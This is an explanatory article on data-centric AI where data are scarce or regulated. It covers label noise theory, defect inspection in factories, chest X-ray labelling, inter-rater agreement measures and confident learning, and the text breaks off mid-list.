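# Data-centric AI where data are scarce or regulated: manufacturing, healthcare and the consequences for safety

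## What is data-centric AI, and why are factories and hospitals short of data?

Data-centric AI is the practice of systematically and repeatedly improving the data used to train and test an AI system, often without changing the model. In the more common model-centric approach, a team takes its dataset as given and works on the algorithm. The computer scientist Andrew Ng began promoting data-centric AI under that name in March 2021. He had previously led Google's Brain research group and then founded Landing AI, which sells inspection software to manufacturers. Engineers had already been looking for errors in their datasets for decades, mostly alone and without much method, and Ng proposed making this work a central, organised part of every project. Factories and hospitals are the standard examples of places where the approach should help, because both have trouble getting data.

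### How a model learns from examples

A foundry that casts impellers, the bladed wheels inside pumps, might photograph each one and use a model to tell sound castings from faulty ones. The model learns from labelled photographs rather than from written rules for what a fault looks like. Inspectors label each photograph "sound" or "defective", or with the name of the defect. A program then trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A hospital can train a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays in the same way, using labels from radiologists.

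A model can match its training examples by memorising them, so developers measure its performance only on examples kept out of training, called the test set. In both factories and hospitals, one of the most important test results is the miss rate, the share of real defects or real cases of disease that the model fails to flag. Doctors usually quote sensitivity, the share caught, instead. Human inspectors can also miss defects. In a Landing AI project, according to an account that Snorkel AI published, one factory inspector missed none of the defects in a set of images and another missed 30%.

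Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the miss rate because it depends on prevalence, the share of all parts or patients that have the defect or disease. If one casting in 10,000 is defective, a model that passes every casting is right 99.99% of the time but misses every defect. *Enhancing the Performance of Computer Vision Systems in Industry* (Nieberl, Zeiser and colleagues, 2025), by three BMW employees and a fourth author, reports a similar result. A model tested on 60 photographs of leather passed all of them, although 28 showed damage, so its accuracy was 53% and its miss rate was 100%.

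Even a properly run test measures a model's performance only under the conditions in which the test images were taken. If the foundry puts a new lamp over the line or the hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the model then receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Ng says in MIT Sloan's *Why it's time for 'data-centric artificial intelligence'* that a seven-year-old X-ray machine and a new one produce different data, and that it is impractical to equip every hospital with machines of the same generation.

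### The data-centric loop

The basic method of data-centric AI is to train a model, study its errors, repair or extend the data that seem to cause them, and repeat. Ng (2021) explains this cycle in a recorded talk, *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, using the example of a system that inspects pills.

Suppose the trained model does well on chipped and discoloured pills but badly on scratched ones. The developers look only at the images of scratched pills, sort them by scratch length and find that inspectors have passed some long scratches and rejected some shorter ones. A model cannot learn a clean rule from labels this inconsistent. So the team picks a threshold length (Ng uses 2.5 millimetres), adds it to the labelling instructions with pictures of borderline cases, relabels the scratched pills and retrains the model. If the model still does badly on scratches, the team may remove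 blurred photographs, collect more images of scratched pills, or make altered copies of existing ones.

Moving a lamp or a camera may improve image data more than any amount of relabelling. *Imaging Systems for Data-Centric AI Development*, one of Ng's newsletter letters, shows the same gear under two imaging set-ups, and the defect is much easier to see in one picture than in the other.

In many companies the people who understand the data barely talk to the people who build the model. Luley, Deriu and colleagues (2023), in *From Concept to Implementation*, designed a version of the loop to address this problem in small and medium-sized manufacturers. Usually, the domain experts hand over a dataset once and the engineers use it as they see fit. In the new design, each batch of labels from the experts triggers an automatic round of training and evaluation. The engineers inspect the failures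 and send specific images back with questions, and the experts reply with corrected labels, more data or an explanation. Because labelling is expensive, the engineers also select the examples likely to help most for the experts to label next. Luley and colleagues found tools for nearly every step, but error analysis was the weakest area because most of the available software suits only one kind of data.

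Data-centric AI is compatible with work on the model, and *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, part of an MIT course, recommends doing both. Its pipeline begins with basic data cleaning and training a first model. The next step is to improve the data with that model's help, and only then to try other models. The course warns against trying other models before improving the data.

### The claim about small and regulated data

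Jarrahi and colleagues, who drew up six principles of data-centric AI, argue that the approach matters even more outside large technology companies. They point to industries such as manufacturing, where training samples tend to be small, and fields such as healthcare, where regulation or practical obstacles make samples hard to produce. They present this as an opinion, not a measured result, and Luley and colleagues criticize their advice as vague for practitioners. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, a letter from the day of his original talk, Ng similarly suggested that teams with fewer than roughly 10,000 examples gain more from working on their data than on their code, though he did not derive the figure.

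Two arguments support the claim. The statistical argument is that a wrong label does more damage when there are few correct ones. Ng relies at least as heavily on an economic argument. A model that inspects pills can't inspect semiconductor wafers, so nearly every factory needs its own system. He describes tens of thousands of possible projects worth one to five million dollars each, and no one can hire 10,000 machine-learning engineers to carry them out. But if a standard model is good enough, the remaining work is deciding what counts as a defect and labelling it consistently, which the factory's own staff can do.

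Kahn (2022), in *Deep learning pioneer Andrew Ng says companies should get 'data-centric'*, also reports a much stronger claim by Ng, that companies with a few dozen or a few hundred well-chosen examples can build systems that work as well as those internet giants build with billions. This claim is about training, and a few dozen examples may be enough to train a model but still far too few to establish how often it misses something.

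### The steel mill and other evidence

The best-known evidence for this is a single project at a steel manufacturer that wanted to detect 39 types of defect in steel sheets. According to Landing AI's *LandingLens Deep-Learning Software Cracks Complex Steel Inspection Code* (2021), the manufacturer had spent years on its own model, which was running in production at 70% to 80% accuracy, worse than its human inspectors. Ng says the target was 90%, and that several teams spent months trying other network designs and training settings on the existing data without any improvement. He says one Landing AI engineer then worked on the data instead and got past 90% in about two weeks.

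The exact figures come from secondary sources. Dovidavicius (2022), in *Data-Centric AI*, gives a baseline of 76.2%, no gain from work on the model and a gain of 16.9 percentage points from work on the data, for a total of 93.1%. 1Cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021), an entry in an online collection of study notes, gives the same two gains. Landing AI's own case study gives 93% accuracy on "critical defects", which may not be the same quantity.

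Ng illustrates the problem with foreign particles, specks of lubricant on the steel that appeared in only about 30 of roughly 10,000 images. Two labellers drew boxes around the specks in different ways. Both ways were reasonable, but the inconsistency made the defect harder for the model to learn, and the fix was to choose one. The example shows the method well but explains little of the result. Thirty images are 0.3% of the dataset, so if accuracy means the share of images the model gets right, and the test images have a similar mix, perfect labels for that defect could add about 0.3 points. The other 16 or so points must have come from similar problems elsewhere among the 39 defect types, or from something Ng does not describe.

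One possible explanation is that the test images also had inconsistent labels, in which case correcting them would raise the measured accuracy even if the model had not changed. Neither Ng nor Landing AI states whether the team relabelled the test images, how many images the test set held, how many of those were defective, or whether anyone outside the company has repeated the comparison. The examples come from the company's founder, and the tools that found the inconsistent boxes are the company's product. The jump from 76% to 93% is too large to dismiss, but outsiders have no way to check it.

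Ng mentioned two more projects in the same talk, one on defects in solar panels and one on surface inspection. He reported "much bigger improvements" from data work than from model work on the solar project, but he gave no figure for either project, so the three gains cannot be compared from the talk alone. Speakers usually dwell on their most striking case, so the gain of 16.9 points may not be typical.

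The BMW experiment is easier to examine because it used public images and kept the same test set throughout. Besides the leather, Nieberl and colleagues worked with 1,300 photographs of cast impellers and set aside 123 for testing (51 sound, 72 defective). After they tuned the model's settings, it reached 83% accuracy but missed 20 of the 72 defective castings. They then froze the settings and changed only the training data. Removing 39 wrongly labelled images raised accuracy to 86%. Adding flipped and resized copies, which also evened out the two classes, raised it to 89%, and adding 59 artificial images of defects raised it to 93%. The model then missed 7 defective castings, which lowered the miss rate from 28% to 10%.

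Results were worse for leather. Adding altered copies of the real images cut accuracy from 53% to 27%, and adding artificial images then raised it to 62%. The reported precision and F1 scores (F1 combines misses with false alarms) imply that the final model still missed about 12 of the 28 damaged pieces. They also imply that the 53% model caught no damaged pieces, whereas the 27% model caught about 13 but rejected nearly all the good leather.

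So an outside group found a gain in the direction Ng describes, but it compared data work only with adjusting the settings of a small network. That network had two convolutional layers (the layers that pick out visual patterns) and was trained from scratch. Nieberl and colleagues cite work by Hridoy and colleagues, who took large networks already trained on general images, adapted them to the casting photographs and reached 99.72%. Hridoy's group may have used a different selection of the images, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But on this dataset a better model seems to have raised the score more than all the data work combined. The experiment supports the claim that data work beats adjusting a weak model's settings, which is narrower than the claim people usually draw from the steel mill.

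### Why factories have so few examples

Defects are scarce mainly because manufacturers are good at avoiding them, and they become scarcer as a factory improves its process. Landing AI's *From Big Data to Good Data* (2022) gives the example of a missing bottle cap. Most bottles leave the line with their caps on, so there may be very few pictures of the fault that the system is supposed to find.

If the foundry casts 10,000 impellers a day and one in 10,000 is defective, it produces one defect a day. With five equally common types of defect, each type turns up every five days on average, so collecting 100 examples of one type takes about 500 days and five million castings, assuming inspectors notice every defect. If they miss 30%, as one inspector in the Landing AI project did, it takes about 714 days. In practice, some types of defect are rarer than others. Collecting 100 examples of a type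 that makes up 2% of defects instead of 20% would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, even if inspectors missed none, and the rare type may well be the dangerous one. The foundry also needs examples for both training and testing.

Few products stay the same for 14 years, or even for 500 days. When a factory changes a design, or its equipment ages and leaves different marks, some of the old examples stop being relevant. Examples from other products are of limited help, since a model learns little about scratched phones from examples of cracked impellers. Ng's example in the MIT Sloan article is a factory that has made only 50 defective phones, so no larger collection of that phone's defects exists.

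A factory with plenty of photographs can still have few that are labelled well enough to use. In Landing AI's experience, only a few production leads and quality engineers know how to classify defects, and they have to do it on top of their normal work. They may have hundreds or thousands of images to label, and their accuracy drops as they get tired.

Manufacturers also have good reason not to share pictures of defects, even when two plants make similar things, because the pictures can reveal how a company makes a product and how often it fails.

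### Why hospitals have data they cannot use

Some medical shortages are like the foundry's. If few people have a disease, there are few X-rays of it, and better record-keeping will not change that. But much of the medical shortage exists because developers cannot get access to examples that have already been collected.

If a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and a condition shows up in one of every 10,000, the hospital sees a case about every 50 days and needs about 5,000 days to gather 100. Fifty such hospitals pooling their data would see about one case a day and have 100 in a little over three months. Factories mostly cannot solve their shortage this way, because different plants make different things, whereas patients in different cities get the same diseases.

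Hospital data are hard to pool for several reasons. Each hospital codes its electronic records differently, so the same diagnosis may look different in two databases. In *Generative AI for Healthcare*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe clinical notes, images, physiological signals and genetic data held in separate systems, in different formats and with restricted access. They also cite annotation bottlenecks, as well as institutional policies and privacy rules that limit what a hospital may share even when its formats match. In *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, a survey of language models for medical reasoning, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) still list data limitations among the field's open challenges.

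The remedy depends on the kind of shortage. If records exist but cannot be used, developers can adopt common formats, pay specialists to label the data, get legal permission, or find a way to train on the records without moving them. These remedies don't help when a defect has occurred only three times. Developers then have to wait for more cases, damage parts on purpose, generate artificial examples, or build a model that needs very few examples. Many projects have both problems, such as those studying a rare disease whose patients are spread across hospitals that cannot exchange files.

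### What large technology companies can do instead

Much of the standard advice about machine learning comes from firms with neither problem. Ng recalls working at consumer internet companies with a hundred million images, where one could train on badly labelled data and let the errors average out. If some labellers draw a box too large and others too small, a model that sees enough of both ends up near the middle, but this fails when everyone makes the same mistake. In Landing AI's *How Data-Centric AI Bolsters Deep Learning for the Small-Data Masses*, a report of another of his talks, Ng says he used to teach people to get more data and retrain if a model failed on the test set. He still recommends this to companies that have the data, and their users supply more every day by searching and watching videos. A factory with 50 images cannot do this because, as Ng puts it, "that's all the data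 that exists".

Even industries with plenty of data can be short of examples of rare events. Web search, recommendation and self-driving cars all have a long tail of such events, and Ng counts these as small-data problems too, according to Towards Data Science's *What is MLOps and Why We Should Care*. A car company may record millions of hours of ordinary traffic but have only a handful of clips of a mattress falling off a lorry.

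## Why do label errors cost more when examples are few?

In another newsletter, *Data-Centric AI Development*, Andrew Ng uses the scratched pills again to argue for improving labels. A model has to learn one number, the length at which a scratch counts as a defect. Ng claims that with m training examples, the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/m if all labellers use the same length, but only in proportion to 1/√m if they use different ones. Ten times as many examples would then cut the error to a tenth with consistent labels but only to about a third with inconsistent ones.

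Ng appeals to learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs, but gives no derivation. The theory supports the 1/m rate. Whether inconsistent labels slow learning to 1/√m depends on the kind of labeling errors.

### Consistent labels

Suppose scratch lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 5 mm and the factory counts a scratch as defective if it is longer than 2.5 mm. If every label follows this rule, the cut-off must lie between the longest scratch labelled "sound" and the shortest labelled "defective". With 100 examples, this gap is about 0.1 mm wide on average, and a model that puts its cut-off in the middle misclassifies about 0.5% of scratches. With 1,000 examples, the gap is about 0.01 mm and the error about 0.05%, so the error falls as 1/m, where m is the number of examples.

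*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives a general formula for choosing among N candidate rules. A sample of (1/ε)·ln(N/δ) correctly labelled examples is enough to find a rule with an error below ε, with probability at least 1−δ. For 100 candidate cut-offs, with ε and δ both at 5%, that is 152 examples.

### Random flips

Angluin and Laird then suppose that each label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half, as when an inspector occasionally presses the wrong button. The correct rule now disagrees with a share η of the labels, and a rule with a true error of ε disagrees with a share η + ε(1−2η). To tell the two rules apart, a learner has to detect a difference of ε(1−2η), and the sample size that guarantees this grows as 1/(ε²(1−2η)²). For the 100 cut-offs with 20% of labels flipped, the guarantee requires about 18,400 examples instead of 152.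 Because ε is now squared, the error falls as 1/√m, Ng's slower rate.

But 18,400 examples are far more than the learner needs. Cut-offs of 2.5 and 2.6 mm give different answers only for scratches between those sizes, so a flipped label on any other scratch counts equally for or against both. To choose between the two cut-offs, the learner needs only enough labels in that narrow band for a reliable majority vote. One is enough if labels are always right. If each is right with probability 1−η, it takes roughly 1/(1−2η)². Random flips therefore don't change the 1/m rate, but they multiply the number of examples needed by this factor, which is 1.7 at 12% noise, 2.8 at 20% and 6.3 at 30%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves the same dependence on η for a much wider range of rules, up to logarithmic factors.

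Some real datasets have noise rates in this range. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that 5.1% of labels are wrong in one set of everyday photographs, where each label comes from one annotator picked at random, and 18.4% are wrong for food photographs with labels taken from the web. If those errors were random, they would multiply the number of examples needed by 1.2 and 2.5, respectively.

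*Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) gives the conditions for the 1/m rate. Flip rates may vary from image to image, but even the hardest image must be labelled correctly clearly more than half the time, and the correct rule must be among those the model can represent. If h is 1−2η at the hardest image and V is the model's flexibility (its VC dimension, which is 1 for a single cut-off), the error measured against correct labels is at most about V/(mh²) when m exceeds V/h². With fewer examples, the guarantee is only √(V/m), which is Ng's slower rate.

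This hardly matters for a single cut-off. A linear rule that combines 49 measurements has V = 50, so it would need about 140 examples to reach the faster rate at 20% noise and about 310 at 30%, up to a constant factor that the theory does not specify. A team with 200 examples could therefore be limited to the slower 1/√m rate even if all its labelling errors are random.

### Labellers with different cut-offs

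One of Ng's inspectors rejects scratches from 2 mm and another from 3 mm, so they disagree about scratches between those lengths rather than at random. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) similarly notes that human experts may find some examples harder to label than others. A 2.5 mm scratch may be equally likely to get either label, which violates Massart and Nédélec's condition.

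If the inspectors' cut-offs are spread evenly from 2 to 3 mm, only 5% of all labels contradict a 2.5 mm rule. If those errors were random, the model would need about 1.2 times as many examples as with consistent labels. But to tell 2.5 from 2.6 mm, the model has to rely on scratches between those lengths, which on average 55% of inspectors label as defects. Detecting a 55% majority takes about 100 labels. Since only 2% of scratches are in that range, the model needs about 5,000 examples, compared with about 50 if the labels were consistent.

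Locating the cut-off twice as precisely takes eight times as many examples. This is because half as many scratches fall in the band, and each vote there is half as informative, which quadruples the number of votes needed. The error in the cut-off therefore falls only as 1/m^(1/3), where m is the number of examples, even more slowly than Ng says.

Mammen and Tsybakov introduced the general condition for this kind of noise in 1999. It lets some labels be arbitrarily close to a coin toss, as long as such examples are rare. In *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) settled a question open for twenty years by proving that the best achievable rate is (V/m)^(1/(2−α)), where α runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when nearly random labels are rarer. Evenly spread cut-offs correspond to α = ½, so the rate is 1/m^(2/3).

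This looks better than 1/m^(1/3) only because it measures a different kind of error. Hanneke and colleagues measure how much more often a model disagrees with the labels than the best possible rule does. Near 2.5 mm the labels are split almost evenly between the two answers, so a misplaced cut-off adds little to that measure. A factory whose customer has specified 2.5 mm needs the cut-off itself to be accurate. Ng's 1/√m is right for a method that fits the whole curve along which labels shift from "sound" to "defective", if it assumes the correct shape. Ng is therefore right about the direction, but the exponent depends on the method and on what counts as an error.

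### An error that every labeller shares

If all the inspectors reject only scratches of 3 mm or more when the specification says 2.5 mm, their labels are consistent, and the model learns the wrong cut-off at the fast 1/m rate. In the example, it then passes every scratch between 2.5 and 3 mm, which is a fifth of the real defects. More examples from the same inspectors won't change that. If they also labelled the test set, the measured miss rate would be near zero.

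The labels in the largest public collections of chest X-rays come from software that reads radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most such software labels a whole report or examination instead of each image, which causes systematic mismatches between labels and images. *Rep-GLS* (2025) adds that radiologists often express doubt, and that turning "possible pneumothorax" into a yes or no creates systematic errors, whereas most methods for handling noisy medical labels assume random ones.

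Angluin and Laird also report a worst-case result by Kearns and Li. If an adversary can choose the errors, then for a very wide class of problems no method can guarantee an error rate below the share of corrupted examples. A habit shared by inspectors or report-reading software has a similar effect, though it isn't adversarial, because the errors it causes never average out.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

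Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, corrupted the training labels of several medical image collections on purpose. One was PathMNIST, which has about 90,000 training images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They spread some of the wrong labels at random over the classes. For the rest they used a trained network to choose classes that each image could plausibly pass for, which is closer to how people go wrong. These are the accuracies for ordinary training:

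| Wrong labels | Best point in training | Last rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| 50%, random | 93.8% | 52.3% |
| 20%, image-dependent | 93.3% | 86.0% |
| 50%, image-dependent | 76.6% | 56.5% |

With random errors, the network had learned nearly everything at its best point in training, even when half the labels were wrong, because each wrong class received only about 6% of the labels. Image-dependent errors concentrate on one look-alike class, which can then have almost as many labels as the correct one. With longer training, the network memorised the wrong labels in every case. Training methods for noisy labels helped, and one, DivideMix, reached 92.3% at 50% image-dependent noise.

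*CliQ-RRG* (2026) reports a similar test on a system that drafts radiology reports, trained on the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest X-rays. Its disease classifier scored an F1 of 0.505 with the original labels, and 0.481, 0.446 and 0.402 after the researchers corrupted 10%, 20% and 30% of them. Each additional ten points of noise lowered the score by more than the last, which is consistent with the factor 1/(1−2η)², although the original labels were also imperfect.

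Both collections are large. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) used 20 to 120 labels, which is closer to a factory's situation, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Uy trained logistic regression models on three public datasets, which contain measurements of breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. Uy flipped up to 30% of the labels, either at random or mostly near the boundary between the classes, and then adjusted the random noise so that the model received about the same share of wrong labels either way.

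Uy found no reliable sign on any of the three datasets that errors near the boundary do more harm, although the theory of differing cut-offs suggests they should. On the telescope data, boundary errors did less harm than random ones at two noise levels, by 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes).

The experiment is a weaker test of the theory than it looks. Uy kept every flip probability below 45%, so no label was completely random, and 120 examples are too few to locate a boundary finely enough to reveal the slow rate. Logistic regression is also unusually sensitive to a wrong label far from the boundary. Still, the result suggests that a few gross mistakes on obvious cases may do a small project as much damage as disagreement over borderline ones.

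Uy mainly asked whether a model should choose which examples people label next, as in the loop for small manufacturers described earlier. When labels were correct, choosing the cases the model was least sure of beat random choice on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 points. These cases can also be the hardest to label. On the tumour data, label errors near the boundary reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than random errors did, at error rates from 2.5% to 20%.

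### Pneumothorax labels from radiologists and from reports

A more realistic comparison uses errors that software actually made. *Detection of Pneumothorax with Deep Learning Models* (Hallinan, Feng and colleagues, 2022) uses 112,120 chest X-rays published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had labelled 5,302 of them positive for pneumothorax, based on their written reports. A pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung, which can make the lung collapse. Four radiologists produced a second version of the labels, with 5,138 positives among 109,889 images. The researchers trained three standard networks on each version and tested them on NIH images and on 525 X-rays from an emergency department in Singapore.

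All three networks did significantly better on the NIH images when trained on the radiologists' labels rather than the software's, according to Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time*. The difference was larger on the Singapore images, where the networks trained on software labels did markedly worse than they had on the NIH images, possibly because they had partly learned how one institution writes its reports, which doesn't help elsewhere.

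The two totals of positives differ by only 3%, but many individual labels can change while the total stays similar. When a condition is rare, a few wrong labels are also a large share of the positives. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) describes 650 X-rays in which two people labelling from the reports recorded 7 and 8 cases of pneumothorax. Readers who looked at the images and settled their disagreements recorded 4, and marked 6 more as uncertain.

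In *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on 6,434 X-rays from a Munich hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Training on manual labels gave an AUC of 0.934, and training on labels extracted from the reports gave 0.858. A model trained on the much larger NIH collection reached only 0.728, though its training images also came from a different hospital.

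Wollek and colleagues suggest that noisier labels explain the gap between 0.934 and 0.858, but their figures make this hard to believe if the noise was random. The extracted labels had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 99.1%, so about 50 labels, or 0.8%, were wrong. Random errors at that rate should reduce performance about as much as losing 3% of the examples. Either the 50 errors were concentrated in some important kind of image, or the two training runs differed for other reasons. The published confidence intervals come from resampling images, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. Hallinan's result, which held for three networks, is better evidence that the source of the labels matters.

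### Why large datasets tolerate heavy noise

Deep networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), one training set of handwritten digits had 1,000 correct labels and 10,000 random ones, so about 82% of its labels were wrong. Given enough data, the networks reached similar accuracy at every noise level. Human labelling errors can also have a fairly small effect. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 training photographs, *Step-E* (2025) reports 83.9% accuracy with labels from human annotators and 85.9% with correct ones, in a single run.

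The digits are another case of majority voting. Random labels fall evenly on all ten digits, so the correct digit still gets about two labels in eleven and each wrong digit gets one. Among 1,100 pictures of a four, about 200 are labelled "4" and about 100 carry each of the other labels, so the correct digit is clearly ahead. Among 11 pictures, the expected counts are only two and one, and a wrong digit will often get the most labels by chance. In the 2017 experiments, training likewise needed a minimum amount of correctly labelled data, which rose with the noise.

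A factory with a few hundred images may have only a handful of each type of scratch. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a single picture of a type has a 20% chance of misleading the model. The majority label among five similar pictures is wrong about 6% of the time, and among 25 it is wrong about 0.04% of the time. Large datasets typically already contain that many similar pictures. A small team also has fewer images to set aside for deciding when to stop training, and the results on bowel tissue show how much a network's performance can fall if it trains for too long. Finally, the tolerance for label errors applies only when they are scattered, whereas inspectors with different cut-offs produce errors that cluster among similar images.

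Random flips multiply a model's error by 1/(1−2η)² whatever the size of the dataset, but a model trained on fewer examples has more error to multiply. Suppose that with correct labels a model's error would be 5% at 200 examples and, at the 1/m rate, 0.05% at 20,000. With 20% of labels flipped, these become about 14% and 0.14%. The team with 20,000 examples may never notice the increase, and it can probably get more examples. The team with 200 would need about 360 more to return to 5%. The foundry described earlier casts about one defective impeller a day, so collecting that many more defects would take about a year.

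### When relabelling is the better use of money

The same multiplier gives a rough break-even point between relabelling images and collecting new ones. If errors are random and relabelling removes all of them, relabelling the whole dataset is worth as much as enlarging it by a factor of 1/(1−2η)² with equally noisy examples, so the break-even point doesn't depend on the dataset's size. At 5% noise, relabelling an image is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.23 times the time or money needed to obtain a new labelled one. The threshold rises to 0.73 times at 12% noise, 1.8 times at 20% and 5.3 times at 30%. For the foundry, a new picture of one type of defect takes about five days of production and relabelling an old one takes minutes at most, so relabelling is the better choice even at 5% noise.

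In a hospital with a large archive, labelling more X-rays automatically can make more sense than having radiologists label them. Wollek and colleagues' software labelled 100 reports in under two seconds. If 3% of such labels were wrong at random, adding 13% more X-rays would make up for the errors with almost no extra effort. Hallinan and colleagues themselves concluded that developers have to weigh the benefit of radiologists' labels against how hard they are to obtain, since automatic labels already give reasonable results in large collections.

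Relabelling also helps only if the new labels are better than the old. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers took an average of 2.3 hours to label 1,344 X-rays, or about six seconds each. Pairs of readers agreed on 94.8% of images on average, which implies that each reader was wrong on about 2.7% of images if their errors were independent. Labels extracted from the radiology reports differed from the consensus of three radiologists on 3.05% of images. Paying one more reader to redo those labels would have made them almost no more accurate, and paying three would have cost three times as much.

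Differing cut-offs take less work to fix. Once the inspectors agree on 2.5 mm, they need to recheck only the scratches between 2 and 3 mm, which are 40 of the 200 images in the example. Throwing away these borderline scratches would remove the images that show where the cut-off lies, so Ng's advice in *The Data Centric AI Approach* to "toss out noisy examples" does not suit this case. For large datasets, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes a common compromise in which experts check a small subset and developers use it to estimate and correct for the errors in the rest.

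If the labellers share an error, the break-even price is irrelevant, because buying more examples from the same source repeats it. The team has to correct the labelling rule and relabel, whatever the size of the dataset. Collecting more examples is better when the labels are already nearly right, or when the dataset has no pictures of some type of defect.

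## How are consistent labels obtained when experts disagree?

Two inspectors who disagree about scratches between 2 and 3 mm may not know it until they label the same pictures separately. The share of pictures on which they agree overstates their consistency, since two people labelling at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this chance agreement.

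### Measuring agreement

Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains how to find pₑ: for each category, multiply the share of items the first person put in it by the share the second person did, then add up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

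Suppose the two inspectors label 100 scratches with lengths spread evenly from 0 to 5 mm. One rejects the 60 scratches that are 2 mm or longer, and the other rejects the 40 that are 3 mm or longer. They agree on the 40 that both reject and the 40 that both pass, so pₒ is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Kappa is therefore 0.32/0.52, or 0.62. On a popular scale, that counts as "substantial" agreement, but the scale's bands are arbitrary, and these inspectors disagree about every scratch between 2 and 3 mm.

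Kappa is harder to interpret when one category is rare. If two inspectors each reject 10 of 1,000 castings but have only 5 rejects in common, they agree on 99% of the castings, yet kappa is only 0.49. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox and offers Gwet's AC1 as an alternative, which estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases, as it does on nearly every inspection line and in nearly every screening programme.

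For the castings, AC1 is 0.99, which is the more misleading number for a factory because one inspector would ship half of the castings that the other rejects. It is safer to report that 50% alongside any coefficient.

Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to three or more people. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI, adds that the same test can compare one person's labels with those they gave the same items earlier. None of these coefficients measures correctness, so two inspectors who both wrongly pass everything under 3 mm can still have a kappa of 1.

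### The defect book

Factories can remove much of the disagreement by writing down their labelling rules in a document that Landing AI calls a defect book. It opens with the purpose of the project and the layout of the images, which first-time teams tend to skip. For each type of defect, it gives a description, the places where the defect can appear, and pictures of common and borderline examples. It also shows counter-examples, which are acceptable marks that resemble the defect. The book includes rules for drawing labels, such as when to put one box around a cluster of small defects instead of a box around each.

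The team tests the book before labelling the whole dataset. Three people, usually a domain expert, a labeller and a machine-learning engineer, separately label about ten random images of each defect. The expert uses experience and the book, while the other two have only the book. If their labels match the expert's, the book contains what the expert knows. Where they don't, the team discusses the image, rewrites the entry and often adds the image as an example.

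Landing AI repeats the test whenever the book changes or a new labeller joins. For the 39 defect types at the steel mill, one round would require 390 images and 1,170 labels. At 30 seconds per label, that is nearly ten hours of work, of which the expert does a little over three. Labelling thousands of images alone would take the expert much longer, and people without decades of experience can do most of the later labelling.

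Ten images per defect can reveal a badly written entry in the defect book but may miss a slightly vague one. Two people who disagree on a fifth of all images of a defect still have an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten. Landing AI says ambiguities in the defect book are the most common cause of model errors it has seen, but it gives no agreement scores from before and after a revision.

### Votes, discussions and biopsies

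A hospital can also write labeling instructions, but measuring a faint shadow doesn't settle whether it is pneumonia. Medical projects therefore often collect several opinions on each image.

The simplest way to combine experts' labels is a majority vote. If each of three radiologists is wrong on 10% of images, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8%. At one minute per reading, having all three read 1,000 X-rays takes 50 hours, compared with 17 for a single reader. Asking for the third opinion only when the first two differ gives the same labels in about 36 hours.

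Majority voting makes labels less accurate for findings that most readers overlook. If only 40% of radiologists can see a particular small pneumothorax, a majority vote of three will miss it 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single radiologist.

In adjudication, readers who disagree discuss the image until they settle on a label or a senior colleague decides. If only one radiologist notices a thin line at the edge of the lung, she can point it out to the others instead of being outvoted. With the same 10% error rates, three readers disagree on 270 of the 1,000 X-rays. If each discussion takes three minutes of each reader's time, the total rises from 50 to about 90 hours. Junior readers may also defer to senior ones, and the agreed label then doesn't record their doubts.

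A biopsy or a later examination provides evidence that the radiologists did not have. Both take little of the radiologists' time, but a biopsy needs a pathologist and carries some risk for the patient, so doctors perform one only when they suspect disease, which biases the labels. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and radiologists detect it in 80 of them. Biopsies confirm those 80, and the other 20 are recorded as healthy. The radiologists' miss rate then appears to be zero, and a model that detects cancer in one of the 20 appears to have raised a false alarm.

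Following every patient for two years would reveal many of those 20 cancers. But the labels would come two years late, some patients would drop out of contact, and a tumour found after 18 months may not have existed at the time of the scan. In a factory, an engineer can check for a hidden pore more quickly by cutting the casting open, but this destroys the casting.

### Confident learning

All these methods become expensive if experts have to apply them to every image. A model can instead pick out the labels that most need checking. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang developed, does this in four steps.

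1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four and predict the fifth, and repeat until every image has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives that class over the images that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
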